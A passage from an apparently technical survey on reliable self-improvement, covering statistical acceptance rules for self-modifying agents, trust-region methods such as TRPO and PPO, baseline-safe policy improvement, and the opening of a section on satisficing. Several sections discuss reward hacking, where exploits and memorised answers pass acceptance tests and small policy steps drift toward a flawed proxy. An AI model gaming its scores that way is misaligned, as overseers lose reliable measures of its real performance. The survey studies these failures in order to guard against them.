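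In another experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the model's answers varied randomly from one attempt to the next. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run on school math, and 72% to 100% of them were useless or harmful. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE averaged less than one change per run, and accuracy stayed about the same.

However, PACE misses smaller improvements, because a candidate must win on at least eight more items than it loses, which is a fifth of a 40-item set. When ZayxShawn made the harmful sentence milder, so that removing it was worth 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average and greedy acceptance gained the full 18. When the improvement was large, a simpler paired test with a fixed number of items did as well as PACE, so most of the benefit in that case came from using a test rather than from the betting.

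### Counting what a change breaks

An average score can also hide damage. A change that fixes ten items and breaks nine raises the score by one item, and greedy acceptance will keep it. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, propose a rule for agents that edit a document of their own working instructions. It counts the wins w, which are items that only the new version solves, and the regressions ℓ, which are items that only the old version solves. It accepts a change if three conditions hold:

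- w − λℓ is above zero, where λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins make up for one regression.
- An exact binomial test shows that the share of wins among the w + ℓ items is reliably above the break-even point of λ/(1 + λ).
- The change breaks no more than a set fraction of the items that the old version solved.

With λ = 1, the test computes the probability that a fair coin would do at least as well. For five wins and three regressions, this probability is 36%, so the rule rejects the change. For eight wins and no regressions, it is 0.4%, so the rule accepts the change.

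Wang, Xia and their coauthors compared SAGE with greedy acceptance on five benchmarks and four language models, using the same method for proposing changes. SAGE broke fewer previously solved items in 19 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and model, and the same number in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a test of work with office documents, the share of broken items fell from 42.8% to zero. SAGE also had the best final score in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. A version that compared wins and regressions without the statistical test achieved 6.2 of those points. The published scores have no error bars, so it is hard to say how much the statistical test adds.

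### Guarantees for a whole run

Both PACE and SAGE limit the chance of error for one candidate at a time. At α = 0.05, a loop that tries 200 useless candidates may accept up to ten of them on average. The calculation also assumes that the choice of candidate did not depend on the test items. A loop that reuses its items violates this assumption, because each new proposal builds on changes that did well on those items.

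The simplest solution is to use new data for every test. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, and replaces the proof with a statistical test. The loop may search for candidates by any method, but it must then freeze one and test it on data that had no influence on the choice. Each test uses up part of an error budget δ. One possible schedule gives the k-th test δ/(k(k+1)), so the first three tests get 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of δ, and the total is never more than δ. The chance that the loop ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is then at most δ, however long it runs.

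This protection can require a lot of data. By Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, about 51,000 fresh items are enough for an 80% chance of confirming a two-point improvement on the first attempt with δ = 0.05. Other tests can need far fewer, but with any test, later attempts need more items than the first because their share of the budget is smaller.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gets the same kind of guarantee from a single reused test set. Its method, REUSE, shows the proposer only whether the loop accepted a change. The test items can then influence later candidates only through the sequence of past decisions, and the possible sequences can be counted. If p of the previous t − 1 rounds ended with an accepted change, and each round had K candidates, there are C(t−1, p)·K^p possible histories. REUSE divides its error budget among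 them.

The number of possible histories grows quickly. With eight candidates per round and three accepted changes, it reaches about 80 million by round 100. A new candidate then needs more than 50 wins and no losses. This is feasible only with large test sets, and Sun and colleagues used 2,000 and 10,000 items.

The task was to improve a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land, over 200 rounds and 30 runs. With 2,000 items, greedy acceptance kept 13 changes per run, nearly one in five of which did not improve results on held-out data. REUSE kept 3.2 changes per run, all of them improvements. A standard correction that splits the error budget evenly over all 1,600 possible tests also kept only improvements, but it gained just 2.35 points, against 7.02 for REUSE. REUSE allocates more of its error budget to the early rounds, when large improvements are still available.

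Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, give a weaker guarantee to accept more changes. Their rule, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that lower the true score by at least a set tolerance. In their main experiments, the limit was 30% and the tolerance was 10 points, so the theorem allows almost a third of accepted changes to do serious damage. In practice, only 2.8% of accepted changes on average failed to improve the held-out score, compared with 45.6% under greedy acceptance. TRUST reuses its data, and its guarantee depends on an assumed upper bound on the resulting bias. Gao and colleagues give no way to determine that bound from data.

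In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that a strict rule for accepting changes can stop progress. They study changes to the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Their rule requires a minimum gain on tasks the agent used to fail and limits the average change, in either direction, on tasks it used to solve. Because the rule treats the whole permitted change as a possible loss, the remaining room for improvement eventually becomes too small to offset that loss. If tasks are scored as pass or fail, the permitted change is 5 points and measurement errors add up to 2 points, the rule can't approve anything once the agent passes about 93% of its tasks. A rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can allow progress beyond that point.

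| Rule | What it limits | Scope | Evaluation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Chance of accepting a candidate that is no better | One candidate | Reused, but the proof does not cover reuse |
| SAGE | The same, with extra weight on regressions | One candidate | Reused, but the proof does not cover reuse |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Chance of ever accepting a change that is no improvement | Whole run | Fresh for each test |
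| REUSE | The same | Whole run | Reused, and the proposer learns only the decisions |
| TRUST | Expected share of accepted changes that lose more than a tolerance | Whole run | Reused, with an assumed limit on the bias |
| Cai and colleagues | Chance that accepted changes gain less than a calculated minimum | One step or whole run | Refreshed after each accepted change |

### Fewer bad changes, but not always better results

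Stricter rules clearly reduce the number of bad changes, but it is less clear that they improve final results. Hu and Tang tested three in a pre-registered study, and none beat greedy acceptance over whole runs with 16 items. On TREC, a standard paired test at the 5% level ended 7.4 points behind greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points behind with the larger one. A rule that picked the best candidate on half the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind on average across the four settings. A threshold calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points behind. The last two differences could be chance, and the study was too small to rule out a benefit of a point or so.

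The same kinds of rules did help with single decisions on fresh data. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. The calibrated threshold did 0.77 points better than that, mainly because it accepted far fewer changes. Hu and Tang tested the published form of PACE only on single decisions, so their whole-run results do not cover it directly.

One reason for the mismatch is that the best threshold changes during a run. Suppose the proposals' true effects have mean μ and standard deviation s, and the measurement error is e. The rule with the best expected result for one round then accepts any measured gain above −μ·e²/s². In Hu and Tang's earlier TREC runs with the smaller model, the first rewrites had a mean effect of +5.6 points and a standard deviation of 8.6. With an error of 8 points, which is realistic for 16 items, the threshold is about −5 points,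 so the loop should accept a rewrite even if it scores slightly worse than the original sentence. Later rewrites had a mean effect of −9.4 and a standard deviation of 7.1, which raises the threshold to about +12 points. The standard test requires strong evidence from the start, when most proposals are good. In eight runs it accepted two changes, while greedy acceptance made 22.

Even in studies that favor stricter rules, greedy acceptance often scored about as well or better. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, PACE had a lower final score than greedy acceptance in four of six settings, and two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine hardly ever accepted a change. TRUST had the highest average gain, 24.8 points, compared with 23.6 for greedy acceptance. In the forest experiment, greedy acceptance gained 7.04 points and REUSE 7.02, even though many of the greedy changes were mistakes.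 A loop can make many small mistakes and still score well if it also accepts the few large improvements. A team that has to know whether each change was an improvement will still prefer the stricter rule.

### Leaving the incumbent's score alone

A theorem about the (1+1) algorithm, which keeps one parent and tries one mutated copy per round, helps explain why greedy acceptance does so well. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2025) studies LeadingOnes, a function that counts the ones in a string before the first zero. With probability q, the algorithm receives the score of a string that differs from the true string in one random bit. Earlier theory assumed that the algorithm measures the parent again in every round so that a single bad measurement does no lasting harm.

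Re-measuring is the greater danger. If the algorithm re-measures in every round, its expected time grows faster than any power of the string's length n once the probability q of a faulty measurement is well above (log n)/n², which is about 1 in 2,000 for 100 bits. Antipov and Doerr prove that if the algorithm measures each string only once and keeps that score, it needs at most about (1+q)·n²/(1−q)² rounds when each mutation flips one bit. With 100 bits and half of all measurements faulty, that is about 60,000 rounds, six times the bound without noise.

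If the algorithm re-measures a parent with 50 leading ones and noise flips the 20th bit, the parent scores only 19 in that round. A copy whose 30th bit has mutated to zero scores 29 and replaces the parent, so the search loses 21 leading ones because of one bad measurement. If the algorithm had used a stored score of 50 for the parent, it would have rejected that copy.

A stored score can be wrong too, but the search recovers. If the score is too low, a slightly better candidate soon replaces the parent. If it is too high, the parent has a zero that the noise hid. Once a mutation turns that zero into a one, the new string's true score matches the recorded one. On average this takes at most n/(1−q) rounds.

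The same distinction may account for much of the disagreement between ZayxShawn and Hu and Tang. Hu and Tang's loop stores each instruction's result on each item and reuses it, so an incumbent that scored well by luck keeps its high score and most later candidates fail to beat it. ZayxShawn measures how much evaluation greedy acceptance uses in paired problems, which suggests that the loop scored the incumbent again in every round. If answers varied randomly, the incumbent would then lose its high score and the next lucky candidate could replace it. The number of accepted changes also suggests repeated scoring, because with stored scores, 1,000 equally good candidates with independent errors would set only six or seven new records on average, far fewer than the 13 to 21 changes that ZayxShawn observed per run.

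The size of the available improvements also matters. In ZayxShawn's main experiment, one change was worth more than 50 points, enough to pass even a very strict test. Many of the changes available to Hu and Tang's loop were worth only a few points, which a strict test can't distinguish from noise with 16 items.

Antipov and Doerr expect their result to extend to other problems, but it may not hold for every kind of noise. On LeadingOnes, an error can raise the score only by flipping the first zero, which has a probability of at most q/n. Errors on a small test set are about as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so incumbents with inflated scores are much more common there. In earlier work, an ant-colony algorithm essentially couldn't solve shortest-path problems with random travel times unless it re-measured its solutions. Storing a score also doesn't make it accurate. A loop can use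 the stored score to decide what to accept, but it still needs separate items to measure how good the incumbent is.

### A better score, not a better proxy

These tests all check whether a candidate would also score better on more items of the same kind. Fresh items can therefore expose lucky results and memorized answers, such as the verse numbers that Codex wrote into its programs. An exploit that works on every item would go undetected, because it raises the score even when the score is measured exactly. ZayxShawn acknowledges that PACE can't certify improvements that the test items don't cover. The guarantee of Wu and colleagues applies only to the score that the designers declared, and it assumes that candidates can't alter the program that computes that score.

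A strict test may favor exploits over real improvements. On a set of 40 items, an improvement worth 5 points wins on only two more items than it loses, so PACE will nearly always reject it. An exploit that earns full marks on every item wins whenever the incumbent fails, so PACE will accept it after eight such wins, with the same certificate it gives a real improvement.

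## Conservative and trust-region policy updates

An acceptance test measures a candidate after the search has produced it. Many reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a policy through trial, error and reward, instead limit how far a single update can change the policy, so that the predicted improvement is likely to be real.

### Why a large update can backfire

A typical algorithm runs the current policy for a while, estimates which actions led to more reward than usual, and makes those actions more likely. The estimates only cover situations that the current policy reaches, and they are based on the agent continuing to follow that policy after each action. A policy that changes a lot reaches other situations, where the estimates may be wrong.

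Suppose a delivery robot takes two corners slowly and earns 1 point per trip. It occasionally tries taking just one of them fast, and for either corner this saves time and raises the reward to 1.1. The algorithm therefore predicts that taking both corners fast would add 0.2. But the robot tips over when it takes both fast and scores −10, so its reward actually falls by 11.

If the robot instead goes fast at each corner with a small probability α, the predicted gain is 0.2α and the true gain is 0.2α − 11.2α². The change helps as long as α is below about 1.8%. At 1% the robot gains 0.0009 points per trip, and at 10% it loses 0.09. *Safe Policy Iteration* gives the general principle that estimates made for one policy are a good guide to another if both lead to similar situations, as similar policies do.

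### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, built this idea into an algorithm that mixes a little of a new policy into the old one. Each round of conservative policy iteration has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate the *advantage* of each action. This is the extra total reward from taking that action once and then carrying on as usual, compared with the policy's average from the same situation.
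2. Find the policy π′ that does best according to these estimates.
3. At every decision, follow π′ with probability α and the old policy otherwise.

The new policy is π_new(a|s) = (1 − α)·π_old(a|s) + α·π′(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy π takes action a in situation s.

Kakade and Langford proved a lower bound on the resulting improvement. In the slightly simplified form that Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) give in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the true gain is at least

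αG − (2εγ/(1 − γ)²)·α².

Here G is the predicted gain from switching to π′ entirely, and ε is the size of the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any situation. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value, and receiving 1 point at every step forever is worth 100 points.

Suppose γ = 0.99, ε = 1, and π′ has an average advantage of 0.1 per step, so G = 10. The bound is highest at α = 0.00025, where the new policy follows π′ at about one decision in 4,000. The guaranteed gain is then 0.0013 points, compared with a predicted gain of 10 for the full switch.

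Such small steps make progress slow. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) proves that the algorithm stops after at most 72γV²/e² rounds, where γ is the discount factor, V is the highest possible total reward and e is the error in finding improved policies. For γ = 0.99, V = 100 and e = 1, the bound is about 713,000 rounds. The final policy is also a mixture of all the policies found along the way, which is awkward to store and run.

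*Non-Deterministic Policy Improvement Stabilizes Approximated Reinforcement Learning* (2016) found in experiments that the randomness of the improved policy contributed more to the stability of conservative policy iteration than its small steps did. The algorithm's step-by-step guarantee depends on accurate estimates. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), the algorithm has lacked a version that keeps this guarantee when a function such as a neural network approximates the values.

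### The lower bound behind TRPO

Schulman and colleagues extended the bound from mixtures to any pair of policies that choose actions at random. Their result led to trust region policy optimization, or TRPO, and reads

η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − (4εγ/(1 − γ)²)·α².

- η(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average.
- L(π_new) is the predicted reward of the new policy, assuming that it visits the same situations as the old one. It equals η(π_old) + Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a π_new(a|s)·A(s,a).
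- ρ(s) is the average number of times the old policy visits situation s, with later visits discounted.
- A(s,a) is the advantage of action a in situation s under the old policy.
- ε is now the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any situation.
- γ is the discount factor.
- α is the size of the policy change. In each situation, add up the absolute differences between the old and new action probabilities and divide by two. The largest result over all situations is α, so a change from 50/50 to 60/40 gives 0.1.

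The penalty contains α² because the prediction already accounts for the new policy's first departure from the old one. As with the robot, the prediction is wrong only when the new policy departs a second time, and the chance of two departures grows with the square of α.

If the new policy is the same as the old one, the right-hand side equals η(π_old). An algorithm that maximizes the right-hand side therefore never ends up with a lower true reward than it started with. This resembles the keep-the-best rule, except that the guarantee comes from a calculation made before trying the new policy.

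At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the penalty is 4 × 0.99/0.01² = 39,600 times the squared policy change. Moving from 50/50 to 60/40 incurs a penalty of 396, but the predicted gain from a change of that size can't exceed 20. A change of α can raise the prediction by at most 200α, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if α is below about 0.005, which means that no situation's action probabilities can move by more than about half a percentage point in total.

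### What TRPO does in practice

Schulman and colleagues thought the guaranteed steps were too small to be useful, so they relaxed the method in three ways. They replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on how much the policy could change, applied the limit to the average situation rather than the worst one, and ignored errors in the estimated advantages. This limit defines a *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one to trust the prediction.

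TRPO measures closeness by *KL divergence*, the average of log(π_old(a|s)/π_new(a|s)) over actions drawn from the old policy. The change from 50/50 to 60/40 has a KL divergence of about 0.02. Schulman and colleagues limited the average KL divergence to 0.01 in their robot experiments. For a choice between two equally likely actions, this limit allows a shift of about 7 percentage points, roughly 14 times the largest shift that the strict bound could ever certify.

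The relaxed method has its own guarantee, but it is very weak. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proved that one such update can lower the total reward by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where δ is the KL limit and ε is the largest average advantage of the new policy in any situation. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the maximum loss is 1,400 points. But if the average loss in every situation is at most 1 point per step, and the discounted steps add up to 100, no policy could lose more than 100 points anyway, so the theorem rules nothing out at these settings.

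TRPO ignores errors in the estimated advantages, which are easier to handle in theory than in practice. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) showed that the guarantee holds despite these errors if the penalty grows by a corresponding amount, so an algorithm with poor estimates has to take smaller steps.

TRPO still worked well in experiments. Simulated robots trained with it learned to swim, hop and walk, and their rewards tended to rise steadily. An otherwise similar method with a fixed penalty instead of a fixed KL limit did well on the easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward. The experiments support limiting the step size, but they don't show that the theorem explains why TRPO works.

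### PPO and clipping

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a simpler successor to TRPO that has become the standard method for training language models with reinforcement learning. For each recorded action, it computes the ratio r = π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s) and maximizes the average of

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A),

where A is the estimated advantage and c is often 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of the range. If an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 50%, the algorithm gains by raising it to 60% but gets nothing for going further. For an action with a negative advantage, the incentive to reduce the probability ends at 40%.

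Clipping removes the incentive to move past the limit, but the policy can still do so. A neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, so an update that helps in one can push a probability past the limit in another. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, also pointed out that every ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect on the first step, however large it is.

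When they trained a simulated humanoid robot with PPO, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit. But the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed within the 0.07 they allowed for TRPO, at least with well-chosen settings. Standard PPO programs also include several other features, such as rescaled rewards and a learning rate that falls over time, and these affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO performed just as well without clipping.

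Other work supports the view that clipping only loosely limits policy changes. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that clipping does not bound KL divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends monitoring KL divergence during training because destructive changes can happen even with clipping.

### Clipping in language models

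A language model chooses one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time from a vocabulary of many thousands. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that clipping works badly for language models because it depends only on the probability of the chosen token. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update, although only about one percentage point of probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 99% to 80%, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO allows the change, although 19 points have moved.

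Qi and colleagues also adapted the TRPO bound to language models. For an answer of T tokens with a reward between −1 and 1, the penalty is 2T(T − 1)·α², where α is the largest change in the policy. With 1,000 tokens, the penalty is about two million times α², so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if α is below about 0.1%. A second version of the bound, which uses the average change instead of the largest, can limit the possible loss but never guarantee a gain, because the predicted gain is at most half the penalty.

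DPPO blocks an update when the model's output probabilities have moved too far, using measures such as the absolute change in a token's probability. To test its stability, researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should get close to 100% on these problems. DPPO did, while two methods without a trust region collapsed, despite the very low learning rates common in such training.

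Very few updates caused the collapse. Qi and colleagues took one of the unstable methods and blocked only the updates that cut the probability of a token in a low-scoring answer by at least 50 percentage points. These made up no more than 0.5% of all updates, but blocking them kept training stable. Blocking only cuts of at least 80 points did not prevent the collapse.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that PPO works without clipping. One likely reason is that Engstrom and colleagues tuned the version without clipping, and a suitable learning rate can keep steps small by itself. Language models also have an extra source of error, because one program usually generates the answers and another does the training, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, this mismatch kept growing in the methods that collapsed.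 A trust region prevented collapse only if it measured distance from the probabilities computed by the program that generated the answers. Measuring from recomputed probabilities, a common practice, led to collapse.

Other recent studies also report gains from replacing the clipping rule. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth et al., 2025) limited the KL divergence at each token and got faster, more stable training, with higher final success rates in math and coding. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo et al., 2026) compared several ways of measuring the policy change. The best version, which weights each token's contribution by the token's probability, scored on average 50% higher in math and 14% higher in coding than the standard rule.

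Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* that a KL limit controls the average change, so a few actions can still become many times more likely in one update. Training can also deteriorate with the usual limits in place. In *ETR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GRPO, a version of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same question. The model's best-of-32 score on competition math problems rose and then fell, as its answers lost nearly all their variety.

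### The limit moves with the policy

Each of these methods measures the size of an update relative to the most recent policy, so over enough updates the policy can move any distance from its starting point.

Small policy updates can quickly add up to a large change, even when each one stays within a KL limit. Suppose a policy chooses a number, such as the force applied to a lever, from a normal distribution with a fixed variance of 1. If an update moves the mean by d, the KL divergence is d²/2, so a limit of 0.01 allows the mean to move by up to √0.02, or about 0.141. After 100 such steps in the same direction, the mean has moved by about 14.1, and the KL divergence from the original policy is 100.

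KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so in this example, n steps in one direction with a divergence of δ each end at n²δ. For 100 steps of 0.01, that is 100. If the steps went in independent random directions, the average would be nδ, or 1. Training is more likely to resemble steps in one direction when the reward keeps favoring the same change.

A KL divergence of 100 means that the two policies barely overlap. The final policy picks a number above 14.1 half the time, while the original policy does so with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵. Yet no single update moved more than 6% of the probability.

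Ratio limits behave the same way. Suppose a language model has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a particular token in a given context, and each update raises that probability by 20%, the most that PPO's clipping rewards. After 72 updates, the model chooses the token half the time. A trust region therefore confines a policy to already tested behavior only for the length of one update. A penalty for distance from a fixed reference policy does restrict total movement, and GRPO's standard objective includes one alongside clipping.

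### Small steps lead to the same maximum

In the cases theorists have analyzed, limiting step size doesn't change the final policy that training reaches, so it can't make a system safer that way.

Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, train policies that gradually turn noise into actions. They add a penalty for distance from the previous policy and prove that, at any strength, the penalty does not alter the improvement step's unique fixed point, which is the one policy that the step leaves unchanged.

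The reason is easiest to see with a single number u in place of a policy. Suppose each round minimizes (u − u*)² + λ(u − u_old)², where u* is the unrestricted optimum and λ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is u = (u* + λ·u_old)/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so less than 1% of the original gap is left after 44 rounds. Once u reaches u*, both terms are zero, so it stays there. If the penalty always measured distance from the starting point instead, u would stay a tenth of the way to the optimum.

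In the same study, performance dropped significantly when Thilges and colleagues removed the trust region, and a very tight limit of 0.01 slowed learning. The limit changed how reliably and how fast the policy improved, but not the optimum it was heading for.

The TRPO bound leads to a similar conclusion for whole policies, at least if the policy is a table with separate entries for each situation and the advantages are exact. Suppose some action has a positive advantage in a situation that the policy visits. Mixing in a little of that action gives a predicted gain proportional to α, while the penalty grows with α², so a small enough α guarantees an improvement. The process can therefore stop only at a policy where no action has a positive advantage, and that policy is optimal if it visits every situation. In 2020, Lior Shani, Yonathan Efroni and Shie Mannor proved that a version of TRPO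 with adaptive step sizes converges to the best possible policy in this setting.

A table-based policy can always improve by small steps until it reaches the maximum, whereas an elitist search can get stuck at a local optimum. Neural networks have no such general guarantee and can stop earlier. Still, DPPO reached almost perfect scores in its stability test, while the methods without a limit fell short because they collapsed. In practice, a system may need a trust region to reach the maximum.

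### Improving on a baseline policy

Other methods start from a *baseline*, a policy already in use, and try to replace it only with a better one. Unlike a trust region, the baseline can stay fixed throughout. *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates* (Tessler, Merlis and Mannor, 2019) describes the aim of such safe policy improvement as finding a policy that is better than the baseline with high probability.

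#### High-confidence policy improvement

Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh introduced high-confidence policy improvement in 2015. The method needs only records of past behavior, so nobody has to run an untested policy:

1. Split the recorded episodes into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a promising candidate.
3. Use the second part to calculate a reward level that the candidate exceeds with confidence 1 − δ.
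4. Return the candidate if this level is at least as high as the required performance, for example that of the baseline. Otherwise keep the baseline.

The probability of returning a policy that falls short of the requirement is then at most δ. Splitting the data serves the same purpose as the fresh test items in self-improving agents. Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the method on a small gridworld, the standard problem of driving an underpowered car up a hill, and a digital marketing task based on real data.

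The difficult step is judging the candidate from episodes that a different policy produced. The method weights each episode by how much more likely it would have been under the candidate. If every action in a 20-step episode is 1.2 times as likely, that episode counts about 38 times (1.2²⁰). A few episodes can then dominate the estimate, so reaching a confident conclusion takes a great deal of data. Standard approximations such as the t-test need less data, but their guarantee is only approximate. Tessler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation an open problem for high-dimensional tasks.

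#### SPIBB

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, decides separately for each situation and action whether the new policy may depart from the baseline policy. Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes published it in 2019. The algorithm counts how often each action occurs in the data for each situation. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

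Suppose the baseline chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the data contain hundreds of examples of A and B but only four of C. If B looks better than A, the new policy chooses B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time. It keeps C at 20% however well or badly those four examples went. An ordinary method would probably switch to C after four lucky results, which is another example of the winner's curse.

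"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" (SPIBB) proves that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than a set margin. This margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the threshold, which is the number of examples required before the policy can depart from the baseline. A higher threshold also leaves fewer places where the policy can improve. The paper tests SPIBB on a gridworld, on randomly generated problems and, in a version with a neural network, on a navigation task. SPIBB remained reliable in cases where ordinary learning from recorded data sometimes did far worse than the baseline.

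Of these methods, SPIBB comes closest to limiting untested behavior. It doesn't make an action more likely until the data contain enough examples of it. But those examples record only the measured reward, so an exploit that the baseline has used a few hundred times counts as well documented.

#### Updating toward the best past network

*Never Worse, Mostly Better* (Khanna, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct use of the keep-the-best rule in this area. Its method, EVEREST, builds on algorithms that keep two copies of the policy network, one that learns continuously and a *target* copy that guides the learning. These algorithms normally move the target slightly toward the learner at every step, but EVEREST leaves the target unchanged until the learner probably performs better.

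In an earlier version of the study, Tessler and colleagues explain that the algorithm runs each network for ten episodes after every 10,000 or 50,000 training steps, depending on the task. It then applies Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, and copies the learner into the target if the learner is better with 80% to 90% confidence. They compared this with two simpler rules. One retests both networks each time and copies the learner whenever its new average is higher. The other compares the learner with the target's stored score.

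Some runs of TD3, a widely used algorithm for controlling simulated robots, reached the maximum score of 1,000 on balancing a pole and then dropped to very low scores. Khanna and colleagues note that researchers often overlook such collapses because they publish smoothed learning curves, which hide the drops.

All three rules made training significantly more reliable than standard TD3, as measured by the largest drops in performance. In the earlier version, with five runs per task, the t-test also gave the best overall performance. The rule with stored scores did about as well as the t-test on the worst short-term drops across all tasks, although both simpler rules were less stable on the pole. This fits Antipov and Doerr's finding that keeping a stored score unchanged can protect a search from unlucky measurements.

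The formal goal of EVEREST is that, with probability 1 − δ, no policy in the run is worse than the one before. The tests alone do not achieve this because, like PACE and SAGE, they limit the chance of error for only one candidate at a time, and a run of a million steps can include about 100 tests. The t-test also assumes that rewards are normally distributed, which may not be true for a robot that either walks or falls over. Testing a candidate also requires running it, so even bad candidates run for ten episodes.

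A second part of EVEREST uses an outside benchmark, such as an older agent, and lets the learner take only actions that are probably at least as good as the benchmark's. This relies on a theorem that an agent does at least as well as the best of several policies if it knows their exact values and always follows the one with the highest value from its current situation. Switching is safe here, unlike in the robot example, because every later switch also leads to a policy with an equal or higher value.

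With partly trained agents as benchmarks, the learner still sometimes fell short of the benchmark, but less often or by less than an ordinary learner in every task tested. It also performed at least as well as the ordinary learner in every task, so a safeguard against getting worse does not have to slow progress. Its performance was 70% higher on the racing game Enduro and 40% higher on a simulated four-legged robot.

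### Small steps toward a wrong reward

All of these methods deal with errors in predicting or measuring the reward. Trust regions make an update less likely to rely on estimates from situations the new policy will no longer visit. Tests against a baseline or an earlier network catch many of the collapses that still occur. But as with the acceptance tests for self-improving agents, every guarantee covers only the measured reward, which may be a flawed proxy.

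Suppose that in the lever example the proxy is the force applied, x, while the true objective is x − x²/10, which is highest at a force of 5. The policy starts with an average force of zero and takes 100 steps in the direction of the proxy, each with a KL divergence of 0.01. The proxy rises by 0.14 at every step. The true objective starts at −0.1, peaks at 2.4 after 35 steps, returns to its starting level after about 71, and ends at −6.0.

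An alarm for sudden changes would not go off during this process, because the true objective never falls by more than 0.26 in one step and every update stays within the trust region. The final policy would also pass a test against the starting policy, since its proxy score is 14 points higher.

The delay can still be useful if someone measures the true objective during training. A team that checked it every ten updates would notice the decline by the 50th, while the policy was still better than at the start. An algorithm without a step limit could have moved the policy just as far in one update, leaving no intermediate policies to check. This safeguard comes from the team's measurements, so it only works if they are better than the proxy.

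More accurate trust regions can also make an algorithm optimize a flawed reward faster. Qi and colleagues trained two language models against a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The predicted reward rose faster and ended higher with DPPO than with GRPO. One of the language models also did very well on AlpacaEval, a separate test of answer quality, so some of the gain was probably real. With a worse reward model, the same efficiency would lead the policy to exploit the reward model's errors sooner.

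Designers can add explicit limits for harms they anticipate. Constrained policy optimization, developed by Achiam and colleagues, keeps a separate total for each type of harm, such as unsafe movements, and looks for updates that raise the reward while keeping each total below its limit. In experiments with simulated robots, it mostly kept to these limits during training. Its formal guarantee has the same weakness as TRPO's, since it permits a violation of 1,400 points at the settings used above. The guarantee also covers only the harms that designers thought to define, so a policy can stay within every limit while its small steps lead toward a harm they left out.

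## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

A trust region limits the size of each update but doesn't determine when training should end. Satisficing is a way to set that stopping point. A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any option reaching a set level, called the *aspiration level*, without looking for the best one. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, described the idea in papers from 1955 and 1956 as an account of how people and animals choose with limited resources. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives two examples: a foraging animal needs only enough energy to survive the night, and a person looking for an apartment stops when one is good enough.

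Satisficing is attractive in AI safety because an agent that needs only a good enough outcome might avoid the extreme plans of a maximizer. Whether it does depends on the design, and people have used the word "satisficing" for at least three designs.

### Three designs with one name

- A *stopping search* examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches the aspiration level. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, treat this as the standard meaning. In their version for repeated choices, the agent tries options at random until one has an average reward above the level, and then stops exploring.
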